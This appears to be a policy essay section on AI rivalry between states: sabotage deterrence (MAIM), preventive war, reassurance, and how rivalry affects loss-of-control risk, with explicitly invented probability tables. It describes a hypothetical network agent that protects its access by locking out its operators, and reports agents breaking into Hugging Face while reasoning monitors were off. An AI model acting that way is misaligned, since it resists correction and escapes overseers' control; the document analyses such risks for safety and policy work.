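Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile. In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja also described security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax".

These weaknesses may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments to protect important projects much better, perhaps with AI systems that find and repair security flaws. They also note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. If covert sabotage and hacking stopped working, a state could enforce its threat only with missiles. An attack on one data centre also doesn't stop chips and algorithms from improving elsewhere, so a developer could eventually do the same work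 in smaller facilities that are easier to hide.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government that gives in to a threat to attack its AI programme loses the programme, and so does one that ignores the threat and is successfully attacked. So a threatened government might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

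The threat of sabotage may not deter a government unless sabotage is very reliable. If success is worth 100 to the government, an attempt costs 10 and sabotage stops it 80 per cent of the time, the attempt is still worth 10 on average. The threat deters only if sabotage works more than 90 per cent of the time. If successful sabotage also causes a further loss of 20, the same attempt is worth −6 on average and the threshold falls to 75 per cent.

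Hendrycks and Khoja say a defiant state would face further losses of this kind. It would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions and justify stronger measures against it. This answer is reasonable, but it means the threat deters partly because the conflict could become much worse than the loss of a data centre.

The proposal also creates a conflict between deterrence and containment. Some of the security measures that protect a laboratory from sabotage, such as controls on who or what can copy a model's weights, also help contain an AI system. A developer that left its project exposed to reassure rivals could make it easier for the system to escape. Clumsy sabotage could also create the misaligned system it was meant to prevent.

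### The argument for preventive war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two main assumptions of people who want America to race for superintelligence: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

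If superintelligence could defeat a country's nuclear deterrent, rivals of the United States would see an American project to build it as a threat to their survival. They would have to attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards they could no longer defend themselves. A full nuclear attack would invite their own destruction, so they might instead use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few tactical nuclear weapons, and hope the conflict stayed limited. A government that otherwise expected permanent subjugation might accept the risk of escalation.

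Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a significant risk of such a war. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The state might keep the project secret, but secrecy is unlikely to succeed for such a large project. Or its rivals might believe they could win the race themselves, but if the race is close enough for them to be confident of winning, the leading state can't be sure of victory either.

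A fast AI advance makes Fearon's commitment problem worse, because a state that expects an overwhelming lead may no longer fear punishment for breaking its promises. It also leaves officials with no similar crises to learn from, and they could start a war because they wrongly believe they are about to lose everything.

Critics mostly dispute the assumption of a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such an advantage may require being far ahead, not just first. A trailing state can often keep the gap small by copying or stealing the leader's models. Superior AI also doesn't immediately produce large numbers of drones or other weapons. RAND suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still overtake the winner later if it manages the risks better. A government that believed this would have less reason to fight.

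Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and a study by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They add that America's adversaries may be uncertain whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether America will get it, and whether America would use it to threaten their survival.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much these doubts could matter. Each probability applies only if the earlier conditions hold. If a state would lose 1,000 from subjugation and 100 from a war that was certain to prevent it, the state should attack only if it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 10 per cent.

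| What the rival believes | A decisive advantage is possible | America gets it | America would use it to subjugate the rival | Chance of subjugation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful about the technology | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| Convinced by the technology | 90% | 50% | 40% | 18% |
| Convinced, but partly reassured | 90% | 50% | 20% | 9% |

A rival attacks if it is convinced that AI will bring lasting military superiority, and waits if it has doubts. American politicians and executives who promise such superiority could therefore make an attack more likely, even if they are wrong about the technology. The last row shows that partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack.

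### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return, but the two regimes work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | Distant instruments can detect most test explosions | A breakthrough may be a change to software inside one company |
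| Countable weapons | Satellites and inspectors can count silos, submarines and bombers | Outsiders can count chips, but better algorithms change what each chip can do |
| The threat | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a project succeeds |
| Source of stability | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that remain open to attack |
| A state that waits | Can still retaliate | May lose its only chance to act |

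The last two rows matter most. In a joint statement in 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union gave priority to nuclear forces that could survive an attack, because a state with such forces can safely wait. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds or becomes too well protected to sabotage. If it sees that point coming, it has a reason to attack early, and its rival has a reason to expect that attack. AI Frontiers describes the possible result as a spiral much like the one Schelling feared.

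Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They say it doesn't require survivable forces, because it relies on sabotage rather than retaliation, and that it only has to work for some years, until states can move to something more stable. They also argue it doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a government whether or not it could identify the saboteur.

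The last argument conflicts with another part of their proposal. They want states to use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival will understand the warning only if it knows that the damage was deliberate and roughly who caused it. A training run that fails for no obvious reason looks like an ordinary fault, and developers will probably restart it.

### Time for safety research, and how states might waste it

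Delay would be valuable if researchers used it well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Deterrence could slow development and give them longer. It would also allow more time for laws and international agreements, which advances in AI can't speed up very much.

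Deterrence could also make misalignment worse. A state that expects its AI to face a hostile power will want a system that seeks advantages over other people and defeats attempts to stop it. Training a system to do this may encourage the power-seeking that Carlsmith warns about. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states would want AI that favours their own interests even without deterrence, so they can't say how much worse deterrence would make the problem.

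In their example of how deterrence might lead to a nuclear war, one state starts to hide its most advanced work. Its rival mistakenly concludes that a particular data centre is training a dangerous new system and considers a missile strike. Secrecy would be bad for safety even if nobody attacked, because fewer outsiders could examine the system or warn about its faults.

The end of a delay could also be dangerous. Chips and algorithms would have kept improving during the delay, so a state that broke the agreement might advance very quickly and leave researchers little time to study the new systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence deserves serious consideration, especially if a catastrophe seems imminent, but they leave open whether it would reduce the risk of nuclear war or of misaligned AI overall.

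### How could a leading state reassure its rivals?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of deliberately building trust. A leading state could show *restraint*, by which they mean convincing its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could.

A leader couldn't show good intentions just by spending money. If a preventive war would cost the leader 50 and dominating the world would be worth 200 to an aggressive leader, a peaceful leader would pay up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 250, since it would also keep its chance to dominate. An aggressive leader would therefore match any payment that a peaceful leader would be willing to make.

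A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, because a leader that keeps its word never incurs it. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 200. Reputational damage is unlikely to be that large, especially for a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Intentions can also change when a new government takes office or the current one becomes more ambitious as its power grows.

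Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. America could give Congress more control over first strikes, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. More speculatively, it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if America broke its promise, although America might be able to take them back by force. No single measure would be enough, but a rival in the situation described in the last row of the earlier table doesn't need complete reassurance.

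Other proposals would make losing the race less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI sector more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack the rival's project.

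All these forms of reassurance mainly concern what a government would do with an AI system it controls. A rival that fears the system will escape needs evidence that its owner can correct it or switch it off. The most ambitious form of restraint could make the system harder to correct. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would refuse to help subjugate other countries and would pass this refusal on to every system they helped to build. To make the refusal permanent, developers would have to limit people's ability to change the systems' goals, even though people would need that ability if the goals turned out to be wrong.

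## How does the same failure differ with one developer and with two rivals?

Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to look after computer networks by installing updates, moving data and blocking intruders. In training, the agent fails whenever it loses access to a machine, so it learns to protect its access, even from the people who run the network. This flaw leads to disaster only if the owner deploys the agent, gives it wide access to important systems, fails to catch the flaw in time, and then fails to contain the damage.

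The agent can be identical whether there is one developer or two rival states, but each stage of the failure may be more likely in one case than in the other. The numbers in the table are invented. Each is the chance of that stage if the earlier ones have happened.

| Stage | One developer | Two rivals | Two cautious rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner deploys the flawed agent | 10% | 20% | 8% |
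| The owner gives it wide access | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Nobody catches the fault in time | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Nobody contains the damage | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| All four happen | 0.18% | 1.6% | 0.14% |

With one developer, the risk is 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.18 per cent, so about two in every 1,000 flawed agents would end in an uncontained failure. With two rivals, it is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 per cent, or 16 in every 1,000. That is almost nine times as high, although the probability at each stage no more than doubles. The comparison starts with an agent that is already flawed, so it leaves out any effect of rivalry on how many flawed agents developers build.

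### Why the stages might differ

A lone developer with doubts about the agent can test it for another six months and lose little except income. But a state with a rival may fear that the rival will field a similar agent first, and the incentives inside its defence ministry may leave nobody time to look for the flaw.

An agent's access depends on what its owner wants it to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risk of losing control of an AI depends heavily on how important the systems it interacts with are and through which channels it can affect the world. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing might be able to create new computing resources, which would help it copy itself. A company could confine the agent to a few office networks, but a navy might connect it to ports, fuel stocks and ship movements because the agent would be much less useful without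 that access.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how the thought that "the other side might be doing it" can persuade armed forces to bring AI into decisions about war. The paper urges extreme care before giving AI that role because, unlike earlier weapons, it can influence what an army decides to do as well as what it is able to do.

A single developer can easily miss a fault. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. According to the public account of the Hugging Face intrusion summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), these monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke in, but they weren't running during the evaluations. Even afterwards, METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts to work out what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has commercial competitors,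 so this isn't a pure one-developer case, but the failure didn't require a hostile state.

Rivalry could make the failure harder to detect by giving engineers another explanation for strange behaviour. If the agent locks staff out of a machine, they may blame the rival's hackers. But the rival's spies and network defenders are also watching, and might notice the fault first. They would then have to decide whether to tell the agent's owner.

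Containment may require help from abroad. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted to shut down only the most dangerous robots and infrastructure but doubted whether the government could. Many of the robots might be imported, in which case foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate. If those manufacturers were in the rival state, they might refuse, or their government might forbid them to help. Each side would also need stronger evidence before switching off its own systems, for the reasons given earlier.

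### When rivalry makes owners more careful

Rivalry can also reduce the risk. In the last column of the table, each government worries that its rival will exploit an unreliable agent, so it deploys fewer agents and restricts their access. Containment is still harder than with one developer, but the overall risk is 0.08 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.14 per cent, slightly below the one-developer figure. We therefore can't use the four-stage calculation to judge whether rivalry increases the risk without realistic numbers.

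Caution at only one stage may not bring the two rivals' risk below the lone developer's. If they were careful only about deployment, and the other three stages stayed at 50, 40 and 40 per cent, they would have to deploy fewer than 2.3 per cent of flawed agents to achieve that.

Multiplying separate estimates for each stage also gives the wrong answer if one cause affects several stages. Suppose that a state spends half its time in crisis. In calm periods the chances of the four stages are 10, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, and in a crisis they are 30, 70, 60 and 60 per cent. The averages are 20, 50, 40 and 40 per cent, as in the table, and multiply to 1.6 per cent. But the actual risk is 0.12 per cent in calm periods and 7.56 per cent in a crisis, which averages to 3.84 per cent. The simple product is less than half the actual risk because the crisis that makes a government deploy the agent also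 makes it grant more access and supervise less.

A connection between stages can also lower the risk. A government that deploys an agent in a hurry may distrust it and restrict its access. Suppose that half of governments deploy flawed agents 30 per cent of the time and give them wide access 30 per cent of the time, and that the figures for the other half are 10 and 70 per cent. The averages are still 20 and 50 per cent, but the risk falls from 1.6 to about 1.3 per cent.

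### Loss of control in smaller wars

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that don't set great powers directly against each other could affect loss of control. Their conclusions therefore apply only indirectly to two rivals such as the United States and China.

They also ask whether smaller wars make great-power war or catastrophic terrorism more likely. For these two dangers, they break the risk into factors that multiply together, then use history and published research to judge whether conflict would raise or lower each factor, but not by how much. For instance, the chance that smaller wars lead to a great-power war depends on how often they occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often this escalates, and how often nobody calms it down.

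They refuse to do this for loss of control, because they think the mechanisms are too speculative and even rough figures would imply false precision. Instead, they assess whether each mechanism is plausible, whether smaller wars add anything to the danger from great-power conflict, and how serious the result would be. The four-stage example supports their decision, because if each figure for two rivals could be half or double the value in the table, the total could be anywhere from 0.1 to 26 per cent.

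Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways in which war could make loss of control more likely or more harmful:

- *Pressure to deploy.* Wars often last a long time and make delay costly. If alignment work is slow or reduces performance, leaders may accept a system with less of it.
- *Wider access.* A long war diverts people and money from administration, and AI may take over their work. A misaligned system would then have more information, more power to act, and more freedom to act without anyone seeing the early signs of trouble.
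- *Harder detection and correction.* Leaders who expect a decisive advantage from AI may build their forces around it, which makes mistakes expensive to reverse. When many AI systems and people interact, failures can also arise between systems that each seem to work properly.

Outsiders might not be able to see what is happening in a war zone, or tell whether an AI system caused it. Even if they could, perhaps nobody would have the authority and safe access to inspect the system or shut it down.

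Kempkey and colleagues have doubts about every part of this account. Commanders at war may prefer reliable systems to powerful but unpredictable ones, and alignment may reduce performance only slightly. AI could strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption, and satellite images could make war zones easier to observe. They are also unsure whether smaller wars would add much to the pressure that competition over AI creates anyway. All three mechanisms depend on smaller states or armed groups getting highly capable AI, and it is uncertain when that would happen.

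The strategic-stability analysis doesn't model how the mechanisms affect one another. Assessing them separately understates the danger if they reinforce each other, and may count the same danger twice if they share a cause, such as the spread of AI. The analysis calls loss of control a priority for further work, "rather than a settled finding".

The argument about access is strongest for fragile states. It is weaker for the United States and China, whose large bureaucracies could keep supervising their AI systems if leaders wanted them to. The problem of intervention probably applies to great powers in another form. The United States and China control their own territory, but neither is likely to let the other's inspectors into a military data centre during a crisis.

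### A contained failure that leads to war

With one developer, the danger from a failure ends once somebody contains it, but between rivals the response can still start a war. Suppose the network agent works for a navy and gets into the rival's port networks through a shared shipping system, then locks out the staff to protect its access. Its owner notices within hours and shuts down every copy. But the rival has already assumed the port failures are the start of an attack and disabled two of the owner's satellites to weaken the rest of it. The owner now has to respond to a real attack, and its explanation about a faulty agent sounds like an excuse to the rival.

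In the example with two rivals, the chance that nobody catches the fault in time is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4 per cent. That includes a 1.6 per cent chance that nobody contains the failure and a 2.4 per cent chance that somebody does. If one in ten contained failures leads to war, this adds a risk of 0.24 per cent, more than the lone developer's entire risk of 0.18 per cent. For the two cautious rivals, the same assumption raises the total risk from 0.14 to almost 0.18 per cent. That is still far below the less cautious pair's 1.84 per cent, but no longer clearly below the lone developer's risk.

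Better containment can increase the combined risk of an uncontained failure or a war. Suppose harsher measures cut the chance of failing to contain the agent from 40 to 20 per cent, but involve attacks on computers in the rival's territory, so half of contained failures now lead to war. The risk of an uncontained failure falls from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent, but the risk of war rises from 0.24 to 1.6 per cent. The combined risk therefore rises from 1.84 to 2.4 per cent. A government might still prefer the harsher measures if it expected an uncontained failure to be far worse than a war.

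Advice written for a single responder can overlook this trade-off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends measures like circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, which includes cases where people depend on AI too heavily to agree on shutting it off. For a system that deliberately undermines human control, the paper recommends a response that escalates in proportion to the severity. This is sensible if the system is the only opponent, but a rival may see the escalation without knowing its target.

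The electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer considers is the most extreme case. The nuclear explosions that create it would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, so other governments would see one explosion after another without knowing how many more were coming. Vermeer warns that without credible signals of intent, even America's partners might retaliate.

The one-in-ten chance of war is a guess, and judging by Cold War false alarms, it could be much too high. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. None led to war. If every alarm carried the same independent chance of war, that chance was probably below 0.3 per cent. But a false alarm does no damage, whereas the agent in the example has shut down real ports. Kempkey and colleagues also cite the political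 scientist Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed to defending allies. In 41 per cent of them, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating. A serious AI accident probably falls between these two kinds of event, so the range of plausible estimates is very wide.

The Cold War also produced dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful management, not low risk. Leaders had hours to decide, communication channels developed over decades of crises, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. After an AI accident, leaders might have less time and much less developed channels.

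The two rivals might also disagree about whether such an accident was possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at 2024 talks in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, says Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. A government with those views would be unlikely to believe that a runaway agent had closed its ports.

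The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, and by May 2026 they were taking the danger more seriously. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that they also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. This could help each government catch faults earlier and understand the other's explanation of an accident. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the limited results of their September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

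### What could replace the invented numbers?

Uncontained failures will probably be too rare to count directly, so researchers would have to measure the stages that lead to them. They would need to measure each stage separately in calm periods and in crises because, as in the earlier example, an average across both can hide most of the risk.

| Invented number | Measurement that could replace it |
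|---|---|
| Chance of deployment | Share of systems with known serious faults that an organisation fields anyway |
| Chance of wide access | Share of fielded agents that can reach critical networks, create computing resources or act without approval |
| Chance of missing the fault | Share of deliberately planted faults that staff and monitors miss, and the time they take to find the rest |
| Chance of failing to contain it | Share of unannounced drills in which staff can't shut down every copy within a set time |
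| Chance of war after containment | Share of crisis exercises in which officials attack a rival after an AI accident, with and without an early explanation from that rival |

Drills could measure some of this. If staff really failed to contain an agent 20 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions and 40 per cent in a simulated crisis, about 80 drills of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The chance of war is much harder to measure, because players in an exercise know that nobody will die.

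New laws could supply data on the earlier stages. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI address loss of control and place obligations on developers. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that finding patterns across incidents requires data from several developers, who could share it in anonymous form. Developers' records would still miss some cases. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered one group of incidents linked to Russian military intelligence without using data from the AI systems.

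The same paper tested its criteria on ten incidents and excluded the one about military targeting, Israel's use of AI in Gaza, as outside its scope. A reporting scheme with that exclusion would collect evidence mainly about civilian systems and little about how often armed forces deploy flawed agents or fail to contain them.
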